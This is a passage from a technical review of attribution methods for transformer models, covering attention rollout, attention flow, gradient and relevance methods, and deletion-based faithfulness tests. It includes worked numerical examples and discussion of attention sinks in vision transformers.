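Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where the important word is usually obvious. Their six-layer model read the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with a marker for an unknown word and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. As a second measure, they used the gradient with respect to each word's input. The table gives the average rank correlation between these measures and the CLS token's scores at the last layer.

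| Model and measure of importance | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer model, replacing words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Six-layer model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The first row shows a large improvement over raw attention. But raw attention from the *first* layer, where each token still stands for its own word, also reached 0.69. This supports the diagnosis that mixing is the problem. It also means that, on this task, multiplying all six layers gained very little over using the first layer's map alone.

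The correlations also seem to depend on where the CLS token ranks. In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, which raises the CLS token's weight on itself without changing the order of the words. Yet the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.32, probably because the CLS token moved to the top of the ranking. An image map leaves that token out, so the correlations may not indicate how well the methods would rank patches.

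All three methods were nearly useless by this measure on a more realistic model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Abnar and Zuidema used only 100 sentences for that test. They present rollout and flow as diagnostic tools that rest on many simplifying assumptions.

Abnar and Zuidema considered flow somewhat more reliable than rollout. Flow tends to give similar scores to a set of heavily attended words, whereas rollout concentrates on a few. When the pronoun was hidden in "Mary convinced John of her love", only the flow scores matched BERT's prediction of whose love it was.

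### An example with three tokens

The two methods are easier to compare on a network with two layers, one head and three tokens: CLS, an object patch O and a background patch B. Suppose the attention weights are as follows.

| Token that attends | To CLS | To O | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| O, layer 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, layer 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

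The usual map shows only the last row, so B is eight times as bright as O. But 80% of B's attention output in layer 1 came from O, so some of the attention to B should be attributed to O.

Averaging with the identity matrix changes the layer 2 row to (0.55, 0.05, 0.4) and the layer 1 rows to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0, 0.95, 0.05) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Three paths lead from the final CLS token to the input O, one through each token in the middle. Rollout multiplies along each path and adds the results:

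$$0.55 \cdot 0.2 + 0.05 \cdot 0.95 + 0.4 \cdot 0.4 = 0.3175$$

Flow takes the smaller number on each path. With only two layers, no two of these paths share a connection, so their limits can simply be added:

$$\min(0.55, 0.2) + \min(0.05, 0.95) + \min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.65$$

The next table gives the scores for both patches. In the second case, B attends only to itself in layer 1, and all the other weights stay the same.

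| Method | O | B | O, if B attends only to itself | B, if B attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.3175 | 0.3525 | 0.1575 | 0.5125 |
| Flow | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Raw attention is the same whether or not B has taken in information from O, but rollout and flow give O a much higher score when B has. They were designed to make this correction.

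Now suppose that B's value vector in layer 2 is zero. The CLS token then receives nothing from B, however much it attends to B, and nothing from O by way of B. Every number in the table stays the same, because neither rollout nor flow uses value vectors. Both methods correct for mixing, but neither can identify an idle sink, which is a token that receives heavy attention but contributes nothing.

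Multiplying attention matrices across layers can make a sink look more important. Suppose every other token gives 20% of its attention to one sink in each of 12 layers, and the sink attends only to itself. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity, so each layer moves 10% of the remaining score to the sink, which ends up with $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, of the rollout score. Real outliers probably distort rollout less, because in OpenCLIP and DINOv2-Large they form partway through the network. In earlier layers, rollout spreads their score over the tokens those patches attended to.

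### What the weights leave out

Rollout and flow leave out the MLPs as well as the value vectors, so they also leave out the register neurons that create the outliers. In addition, the attention weights they use are never negative. If one patch raises the score for "dog" and another lowers it by the same amount, their effects cancel, but rollout counts both as positive contributions. Chefer and colleagues give this as one reason rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

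Averaging over heads gives an idle head as much influence as one that determines the answer. Abnar and Zuidema describe a variant for studying one head at a time, but it still averages the heads in all the layers below.

Rollout and flow also each produce a single map per image, whichever class is being explained. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the same map has to explain both the "dog" score and the "cat" score. If the network recognises the animals from different patches, the map must be a poor explanation of at least one score.

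The fixed share of the residual connection affects the result. The next table repeats the first case of the example with shares other than 0.5.

| Share of the residual connection | Rollout for O | Rollout for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.573 | 0.326 |
| 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.353 |
| 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.200 |

O scores well above B when the residual connection is weak but well below B when it is strong, and most of the total (0.69) then stays with the CLS token. So the patch that rollout ranks first can depend on a residual weight that nobody measured. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites evidence that attention has a fairly small effect in BERT compared with the residual connection, so a residual share of 0.5 would be too low there. The right share probably also differs between layers, as the nearly finished CLS token in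 the last layer of DINOv2-giant suggests.

Rollout uses the identity matrix to represent residual paths, so the survey *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) is too harsh in listing them among the things rollout ignores. Its other criticism, that rollout assumes information flows linearly through a nonlinear network, is correct.

### Replacing the weights with measured contributions

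Ferrando and colleagues keep the multiplication but change what goes into the matrices. For each token $i$, they write the output $y_i$ of an attention block as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each input token $j$, plus a constant. Each $T_i(x_j)$ combines the attention weights with the value vectors of all heads and with layer normalisation, and $T_i(x_i)$ also contains the residual connection at its real strength. The contribution of token $j$ depends on how close its vector is to the output:

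$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

The subscript 1 means that the length is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues chose this length because the ordinary one squares every coordinate, so a few huge coordinates dominate it.

Suppose the output is (2, 0) and two tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0) and (−1, 0), which lie at distances 1 and 3 from the output. The first token gets all the credit, and the second, whose vector points in the opposite direction to the output, gets none. Scoring by vector length instead would give the second token a quarter of the credit.

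The method, called ALTI, multiplies these contribution tables across layers as rollout does. It corrects how rollout handles value vectors, heads and residual connections, but still leaves out the MLPs and the class. On three language models, it scored better than gradient-based methods in tests that delete words. Ferrando and colleagues did not test it on images.

### Adding relevance and gradients

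Chefer and colleagues start from the class instead. They use *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which assigns a relevance of 1 to the score of the chosen class and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, and the rule keeps only the positive products:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{j'} (x_{j'} w_{j'i})^+}\, R_i$$

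Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_{ji}$ is its weight, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Residual connections make this unstable because they add two vectors that can nearly cancel. If the parts are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and a proportional split gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two sides according to the absolute size of their totals, which gives 0.5003 and 0.4997 in this example.

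At each attention step, they multiply the relevance $R$ of every attention weight by its gradient $\nabla A$, the rate at which the class score changes as that weight grows. They then set negative products to zero, average over the heads, add the identity matrix and multiply the layers together:

$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)} \odot R^{(\ell,h)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}_L \bar{A}_{L-1} \cdots \bar{A}_1$$

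The symbol $\odot$ multiplies corresponding entries. Replacing the product of gradient and relevance with $A$ would give ordinary rollout without the halving.

The gradient repairs several omissions at once. The output of a head for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, so the class score $y_c$ changes with the weight $a_{ij}$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

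If the value vector $v_j$ is zero, the gradient is also zero, so the idle sink disappears from the map. The gradient is negative when the token lowers the class score, and it differs between classes. It is close to zero for a head whose output hardly affects the prediction.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the method. They dropped relevance propagation and multiplied the gradient by the attention weight itself. Starting from $R = I$, each layer updates the map by

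$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(h)} \odot A^{(h)}\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

In the earlier example where B's value vector in layer 2 is zero, if the gradient is 0 for the weight on B in layer 2 and 1 for every other weight, the map gives O a score of 0.63 and B a score of 0.45, whereas rollout ranked B first both when B attended to O and when it didn't. B still gets some credit because the CLS token attended to it in layer 1. The map's scores are the same in both cases because nothing passes through B in layer 2.

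Gradients don't remove every artefact. A broadcasting sink can still raise a class's score, in which case its gradient is positive and the spot stays on the map.

Because the methods from both papers set negative products to zero, they still have a milder form of the fault that Chefer and colleagues found in rollout. If one head contributes 0.3 to a class through a patch and another contributes −0.3, the true effect is zero, but clipping each head before averaging gives 0.15.

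An ablation in the first paper suggests that combining layers helps only modestly. Chefer and colleagues turned their maps of ImageNet photographs into object masks and measured their overlap with reference outlines. The full method scored 61.95%. Using only the last layer, with no multiplication across layers, lowered the score to 59.93%, and replacing the gradients with attention weights lowered it to 59.88%. Using a single layer near the input gave 39.06%. The full method also did best in their masking tests and the single layer near the input did worst, while the other two versions had similar results.

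### Gradients in the flow network

*Generalized Attention Flow* makes a similar change to attention flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) try three kinds of capacity, each averaged over heads: the attention weights, the positive part of their gradients, and the positive part of weight times gradient. They call the last version AGF. It uses the same quantities as the second method of Chefer and colleagues, so it depends on value vectors, sign and class in the same way. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's definition does not add the identity matrix for the residual connection.

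They also point out that when flow is sent to several input tokens at once, the maximum total can be divided among them in more than one way. This doesn't affect Abnar and Zuidema, who solve one problem per input token and use only the maximum, but later work sent flow to all the input tokens at once and used the amount that reached each one. In the first case of the three-token example, a total of 1 can leave the final CLS token, and O can receive anything from 0 to 0.65 of it without reducing the total. The amount an algorithm returned for O would be more or less arbitrary.

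Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the solution unique by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through a connection approaches zero or the connection's full capacity. They prove that the resulting scores are *Shapley values*, which divide a payoff among the members of a group in a way that satisfies several fairness conditions.

The proof is weaker support than it sounds. It defines the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of the flows through its members, so each token's Shapley value is its own flow. The definition doesn't involve running the model without a token, so the scores could be Shapley values in this sense and still be unfaithful.

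Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked between 10% and 90% of the words in a text, starting with the highest-scoring words, and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the method gave high scores to words that the prediction depended on. "Relevance" refers to Chefer and colleagues' first method.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Relevance | AGF |
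|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, single sentences) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.427 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.355 | 0.498 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.375 | 0.439 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, although it had reached a correlation of 0.71 on verb number. This suggests that its early success depended on the task or the small model. Plain flow did slightly better than raw attention on four datasets, and adding gradients to flow helped on all five.

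AGF had the largest drop of any tested method on every dataset except Yelp, where two others did better. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute this to the slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews, which seems to be a guess. All the datasets contain text, and the optimisation gets slower as the number of tokens grows. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report running times comparable with those of other methods, but that doesn't establish how AGF would perform on an image with hundreds or thousands of patches.

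### Measuring the residual share

The relevance method still adds a fixed identity matrix at every layer and averages the heads equally once the gradients are in. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, try to measure both. Their method, GradSkip, weights each head by its gradients and by how concentrated its attention is. It then divides the relevance of each layer between the attention path and the residual path. The share of the attention path is

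$$\beta = \frac{\sum \lvert \nabla O^{\ell} \odot O^{\ell} \rvert}{\sum \lvert \nabla O^{\ell} \odot O^{\ell} \rvert + \sum \lvert \nabla O^{\ell} \odot O^{\ell-1} \rvert}$$

where $O^\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and the sums run over all tokens and coordinates.

GradSkip scored 0.45 with ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, in a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of relevance. The first method of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.29. GradSkip needed 69 billion arithmetic operations per map, compared with 378 billion for the other method. The scores for DeiT-Base were similar, at 0.47 and 0.29.

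The scores are good evidence that the method as a whole works on these models, but the formula may not do what Buratti and colleagues intend. When a layer leaves its input unchanged, they want most of its relevance to go through the residual path. In such a layer $O^\ell$ equals $O^{\ell-1}$, and $\beta$ is exactly 0.5, the same share as in rollout. The formula gives the intended result only if $O^\ell$ means the output of the attention path before the residual connection adds the input.

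GradSkip could also have trouble with artefacts. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one background patch gets a high weight by the concentration measure. The method also multiplies each attention weight by the length of the attended token's vector, which favours high-norm tokens. The gradients may counteract both effects. Running GradSkip on DINOv2-giant or OpenCLIP, with a classifier on top, would test this.

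## Tests of attention maps as explanations

Researchers usually test whether a heat map is faithful by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the model's output changes. If the map ranks the patches correctly, hiding the highest-ranked ones should quickly lower the predicted class's probability. Gradient-based methods have beaten rollout in most such tests, but the results depend heavily on the images, the score and what replaces the hidden patches.

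### Deletion, insertion and correlation

In a *deletion test*, the researcher blanks out pixels or patches from the most to the least important and records the probability of the originally predicted class $c$ at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{-f})\, df$$

Here $x_{-f}$ is the image without the top-ranked fraction $f$ of its pixels. A lower score is better. An *insertion test* starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

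Some researchers also delete the least important patches first, which should keep the probability high for as long as possible. They subtract the area for the usual order from the area for the reverse order. Suppose a picture of a dog is divided into quarters and the dog's head fills one of them.

| Order of deletion | Nothing hidden | 1 quarter hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | All hidden | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
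| Head first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Head last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The difference is 0.45. If a map ranked the patches at random, the difference between the two orders would average zero. A deletion score on its own is hard to interpret unless the researchers also measure the score for a random order, which varies with the model, the images and whatever replaces the deleted patches.

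To compute a *faithfulness correlation*, a researcher blanks many random sets of pixels, adds up the map's values within each set, and correlates these sums with the resulting changes in the model's output. The test doesn't require ranking the pixels.

### Overlap with the object

Overlap with a reference outline measures plausibility, because the outline comes from a human annotator and not from the model. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, measured both overlap and faithfulness for a ViT-B/16. On ImageNet photographs, rollout overlapped with the object more than the relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues did (Jaccard similarity of 0.3597 against 0.2029), but it was less faithful (difference between the two deletion areas of 0.2685 against 0.3404).

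The relevance maps had low overlap because they marked only a small part of the object. Su and Luo scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above 0.5. In the resulting relevance masks, 91% of the pixels lay on the object, but the masks covered only 22% of it. If a classifier recognises an animal by its face, a faithful map would mark the face and score badly against an outline of the whole body.

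Su and Luo faced a similar conflict when tuning their own method, BiCAM, which multiplies attention weights, value vectors and class gradients in the later layers, keeps the negative results and adds up the layers. On VOC photographs, using the last 8 of 12 layers gave an overlap of 0.3700 and a faithfulness score of 0.4626. Using all 12 lowered the overlap to 0.2840 but raised faithfulness slightly, to 0.4746. They chose 8 layers, which gave the better-looking maps.

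Some measures of overlap are also very easy to score well on. One is the *Pointing Game*, which counts how often a map's brightest pixel lies inside the box around the object. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used it to test a ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with detailed outlines. Rollout's brightest pixel landed in the box 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random pixel.

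Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by how strongly the class score responds to them, reached 93%. However, only 56% of the total brightness in its maps lay within the object's exact outline, compared with the 18% expected from a random map. Nishankar and colleagues did not compute this stricter measure for rollout.

The 61% also bears on Point-in-Box, the similar measure Shi and colleagues used to test patch scores. They found a score of 42.7% for a label-trained vision transformer. If their boxes were as large, that score would be well below chance, making it stronger evidence of a preference for background than it seemed when chance was assumed to be about 40%.

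### What takes the place of a hidden patch

Photographs with blank squares are rare in training data, so blanking out part of an image may change a model's output because the image is unusual rather than because useful information is missing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured this effect in a classifier of breast MRI scans. A DINOv3 encoder processes each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices to predict no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one.

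The experiments hid patches in four ways. Three replaced the pixels with a fixed value, and the fourth, *attention masking*, left the pixels alone but stopped the network from attending to the patch. The table gives deletion scores for hiding patches in random order and for the two methods that did best. Gradient attention rollout adds class gradients to rollout.

| How the patches were hidden | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
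|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely dark fill | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Extremely bright fill | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With the extremely dark fill, a random order did almost as well as the best method. The fill value lay far outside the range of real scans, so a few dark patches probably disrupted the model regardless of their position. With attention masking, the gap between the random order and the best methods was about 20 times as large. Someone who used only the dark fill might conclude that none of the maps contained useful information.

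Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, and the results in their table support this for their model. In a model with bright spots, however, attention masking and pixel replacement would measure different things. If a researcher blanks the pixels of an outlier patch, the patch still has a token, and outliers tend to form on uniform patches. The model may therefore keep using that token as before. Attention masking removes the token, along with any image-wide information it holds.

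Attention masking also removes a token that idle heads may need to attend to. OpenCLIP, for example, lost accuracy when Jiang and colleagues switched off its register neurons, but regained it when they added a constant key and value. Masking a sink could therefore lower the output even if the sink held no information about the image. Finding out which part of the picture mattered would require changing the pixels, because attention masking only shows whether the model needed the token.

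### One object or two

Su and Luo blanked the 196 patches of each image one at a time, in both orders. The table gives the difference between the two areas, averaged over five runs. AGCAM also combines attention with gradients.

| Images | Rollout | Relevance propagation | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.2685 | 0.3404 | 0.3691 | 0.3824 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.1481 | 0.4030 | 0.4270 | 0.4626 |
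| COCO, two classes | 0.1805 | 0.3980 | 0.4141 | 0.4410 |

Rollout is clearly better than a random order, which would score about zero, but it comes last on every dataset. Its score also falls from ImageNet to the two-class images, while the other methods' scores rise. This is probably because rollout gives the same map for every class, whereas the other methods use the gradient or relevance of one class.

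If this explanation is right, gradient-based methods should lose most of their lead when they too have to produce one map for all classes. Poolpol and colleagues tested this by averaging each method's maps over the three diagnoses. The scores below are for attention masking.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
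| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient attention rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |

Both attention methods beat a random order and came close to the best scores for averaged gradient maps, which were 0.403 for deletion and 0.568 for insertion (from two methods not in the table). Much of the advantage of gradient methods therefore seems to come from the class they are given. The averaging may exaggerate this, because Poolpol and colleagues also took the absolute values of the gradients, which removes the difference between evidence for and against a class. They don't claim that their averaged versions are the best possible.

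This is also one of the few direct tests of the usual last-layer map. The map did about as well as rollout, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely on both scores. The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right for 57% of them. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the ranking of methods might change with a better one.

### The exception on semiconductor wafers

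Rollout's best result comes from industrial inspection. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained classifiers to name the pattern of defects, such as a ring or a scratch, in maps of semiconductor wafers that mark each chip as working or defective. They trained one of the classifiers, a ViT-Tiny vision transformer, from scratch on 64 by 64 pixel images with a patch size of 4 pixels.

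They also tested a ViT-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs, to classify each product as defective or not. The table gives deletion scores for the two transformers.

| Method | Wafer maps | MVTec |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |

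The wafer score for last-layer attention is an average over three training runs, while the other scores come from one run. Over three runs, rollout averaged 0.211. Its worst run scored 0.223, which is better than the 0.340 from the best run for last-layer attention, so the advantage of combining layers is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs. Last-layer attention was still better than a random order.

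The comparison with Grad-CAM is much less informative. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last layer, and the example they print is blank. Nishankar and colleagues explain that this can happen when the classifier uses only the CLS token, because the patch tokens that leave the last layer then have no effect on the class score and receive no gradient. They therefore applied Grad-CAM at the input to the last layer.

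If Jia and colleagues used the layer's output, their Grad-CAM ranking was arbitrary, which would explain why it did no better than chance. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on the MRI scans, so the wafer result is weak evidence that rollout is more faithful than a working gradient method.

RISE beat rollout on both datasets. It runs the model on randomly masked copies of the image and gives a high score to areas that tend to be visible when the model is confident. This is very close to what the deletion test measures, and Jia and colleagues filled the hidden areas with zeros in both. RISE therefore has a built-in advantage on that test. It also needs 4,000 runs per image, whereas rollout needs one.

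RISE's lead over rollout on MVTec is not very secure either. Rollout did better in the insertion test, scoring 0.855 against 0.792. The RISE masks used a coarse grid of 8 by 8 cells. RISE's deletion score rose to 0.989 with 16 by 16 cells and was 0.914 with 32 by 32, both worse than rollout's 0.770. Jia and colleagues tried the finer grids on only 50 images, but such large changes suggest that RISE beats rollout only in particular settings.

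The high deletion scores on MVTec may come from the blank patches. On a wafer map, zero is the normal background value, so blanking a defective chip leaves a fairly ordinary picture. On a photograph of leather, a blank square could look like damage. The classifier would then still label the image defective after the real defect was removed, and the score would stay high even for a perfect map. Random masks would also make almost every copy look defective, so the classifier's outputs would give RISE little information about where the defect is. Blanking patches in photographs of undamaged products would show whether this is happening.

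Jia and colleagues suggest instead that pretrained models differ more from one another internally, and that their attention matches the new task less closely.

On the wafer maps, too, rollout's lead over the other models depended on the fill. When Jia and colleagues blurred the selected pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score on ViT-Tiny rose to 0.693, behind Grad-CAM on a ResNet, a convolutional network, which now did best at 0.559. They argue that a compact group of defective chips may still be recognisable after blurring, so the test underrates accurate maps. That is possible, but they don't report blur scores for a random order or for last-layer attention, so the blur test doesn't show whether rollout still ranked the pixels better than chance.

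Plausibility and faithfulness also ranked the methods differently on MVTec. Rollout had the highest overlap with the marked defects, at 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the three other models, but it had the worst deletion score of the four. The overlap scores need some caution because each mask kept the brightest half of the map, so a defect that covers 10% of the image can't score above 0.2, however accurate the map is.

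### Why the studies disagree about rollout

Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Both of Jia and colleagues' transformers are ViT-Tiny models, yet rollout did very well on the wafers and poorly on MVTec. The wafer model was trained only on wafer maps, while the MVTec model started from ImageNet pretraining. However, none of these studies varied model size alone.

The number of objects better explains the drop on VOC and COCO. A wafer map usually has one pattern, so an attention map that ignores the class loses little. But MVTec photographs also show only one product each, and rollout still had trouble with them.

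The choice of gradient method also affects the comparison, since rollout looked strong next to a version of Grad-CAM that seems to have failed and weak next to versions that worked. The metric and the fill can reverse close comparisons, as the MVTec insertion scores and the blurred wafers show. Comparisons with a random order on the same model depend least on such choices, and in these, rollout and last-layer attention did better than chance on wafers and MRI scans. Su and Luo's difference scores support this for rollout on photographs.

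### Stable but nearly flat maps

Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked 13 methods on ViT-B/16, measuring how much each map changed when they altered the image slightly. Rollout's maps changed the least, with a score of 0.090, compared with 0.186 for RISE and 1.939 for Grad-CAM.

But rollout's maps were also almost flat. Their *sparseness*, which is close to zero when all parts of a map are equally bright, was 0.126, compared with 0.706 for Grad-CAM. Only RISE had flatter maps. A completely uniform map would never change, so high stability means little for a map this flat. Jia and colleagues describe sparse, high-contrast hot spots on the wafers, so rollout's maps are not flat in every model.

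Rollout's faithfulness correlation was −0.023, but the scores for all methods and models were close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between methods ($p = 0.57$). They left rollout out of that test because the test requires methods that work on every model, and rollout doesn't work on the convolutional one.

The design of the measurement probably explains the lack of signal. Each correlation used only 20 random sets of pixels. If a map had no relation to the output, correlations from 20 points would still vary from image to image, with a standard deviation of about

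$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20-1}} \approx 0.23$$

Nishankar and colleagues observed values between 0.22 and 0.25. Each set also contained only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, and hiding so few scattered pixels can hardly change the output. Larger sets made of whole patches might give a usable score.

Another measure, the *faithfulness estimate*, hides pixels in larger steps and compares the changes in output with the map's values. Rollout had the lowest score of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, at −0.120. This is slight evidence against rollout, because the differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The estimate for a single method can change sign between models. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on a ResNet and −0.093 on MaxViT, a transformer with a different attention pattern from ViT-B/16.

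Some researchers have nevertheless built stability into the definition of faithfulness. In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed a "faithful" vision transformer, which adds random noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments with ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. In the original definition, a map $f$ is faithful if two conditions hold for every image $x'$ close enough to $x$. The prediction must stay nearly the same, and the most important patches must overlap:

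$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lvert T_k(f(x')) \cap T_k(f(x)) \rvert \ge \beta$$

where $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked patches and $\beta$ is the required overlap. If 8 of the top 10 patches stay the same, the overlap is 0.8.

Kurek and colleagues object that this definition measures only stability. A map that always marked the ten patches in the centre would have a perfect overlap of 1, whichever patches the model had used. The definition does not compare the map with the effect of hiding a patch.

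Kurek and colleagues' experiments broadly agreed with the original results, which concern how well explanations withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. This robustness is useful if someone might tamper with the input, but it doesn't show that attention maps reflect what the model relies on. Kurek and colleagues also found a counterexample to one of the original theorems and considered the proof of another insufficient.

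### Pruning tokens by attention

Systems that answer questions about pictures provide a practical test of attention weights. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 visual tokens and passes them to a language model, whose attention step needs much more computation as the number of tokens grows. Several methods reduce this computation by keeping only the tokens to which the encoder's CLS token attends most. This is like a deletion test that removes the least attended tokens first. If attention measured importance, the system should still answer well.

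In *SinkPruner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens are kept by methods that rank them by attention. In the vision encoder they studied, most token norms were below 60, but about 1% of tokens formed a separate group with norms from roughly 60 to 250. These high-norm tokens came mostly from uniform background and consistently received the most attention from the CLS token. Ranking by attention therefore keeps them first and may discard more useful tokens.

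High-norm tokens waste only a few of the places left after pruning. A method that removes 89% of the 576 tokens keeps 64. About 1% of the 576 are high-norm, so they could take at most about six of those 64 places. Li and colleagues write that these tokens heavily dominate the selection, which can be true of the first few ranks but not of all 64. The problem would become serious if a system kept only ten or twenty tokens.

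SinkPruner averages the 1% of tokens with the highest norms into a single token. From the rest, it keeps those with the highest CLS attention, along with others that add variety, and then drops tokens that don't match the question. With 89% of the visual tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5 kept 96.5% of its original performance and Qwen2.5-VL kept 91.8%. Li and colleagues also report that SinkPruner's visual-token filter improves existing pruning methods. Since the filter does more than remove high-norm tokens, the gain doesn't show exactly how much harm those tokens cause.

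The method still relies on CLS attention after setting the high-norm tokens aside. Its success suggests that the remaining weights contain some useful information about which patches matter, although the other steps also contribute. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the weights come from the image encoder but the language model produces the answer. Pruning tests whether the encoder's attention predicts which patches matter for the language model's answer, not whether it explains the encoder's own output.

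Li and colleagues argue that high-norm tokens are redundant because they are very similar to one another. But a large component shared by all these tokens could hide smaller differences that carry information. The same caveat applies to the angles that Wang and colleagues measured in DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence of redundancy, since the LLaVA model's average benchmark score stayed the same when they removed the encoder's outliers.

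### Whether the tested models had bright spots

Of all these studies, only Li and colleagues' examined high-norm tokens directly. The masking experiments used models in which the spots are absent, less well documented or simply unmeasured:

| Study | Vision transformers tested | Evidence about bright spots |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Luo | ViT-B/16 | Not measured |
| Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16, for rollout | Not measured; DINOv2 left for future work |
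| Jia and colleagues | ViT-Tiny | Recurring hot spots at the wafer's edge |
| Poolpol and colleagues | DINOv3 | Not measured; DINOv3 has registers |
| Kurek and colleagues | ViT-Base, DeiT-Base | Not a test of artefacts |

ViT-B/16 may well have high-norm outlier tokens, since Shi and colleagues found them in a vision transformer trained on labels. Jia and colleagues attribute the hot spots at the edge of the wafer to the boundary between wafer and background. The hot spots could also be attention sinks, but there is no way to tell without the norms or the value vectors. None of these masking experiments used DINOv2-giant or OpenCLIP, the models in which researchers have studied the spots most closely.

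Deletion scores would be a poor way to detect the spots, because they depend only on the order of the patches. If three irrelevant background patches out of 196 come first in the ranking and the rest are in the correct order, the curve starts to fall three steps late, which adds at most 3/196, or 0.015, to the deletion score. Subtracting one deletion area from the other could roughly double the effect, to 0.03.

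On the two-class VOC images, rollout scored 0.25 lower than relevance propagation. Three misplaced patches alone can't account for a gap that large, but a sink could also distort the scores rollout gives to other patches. A good deletion score doesn't mean that a map is readable, because the same three patches could still dominate the colour scale.

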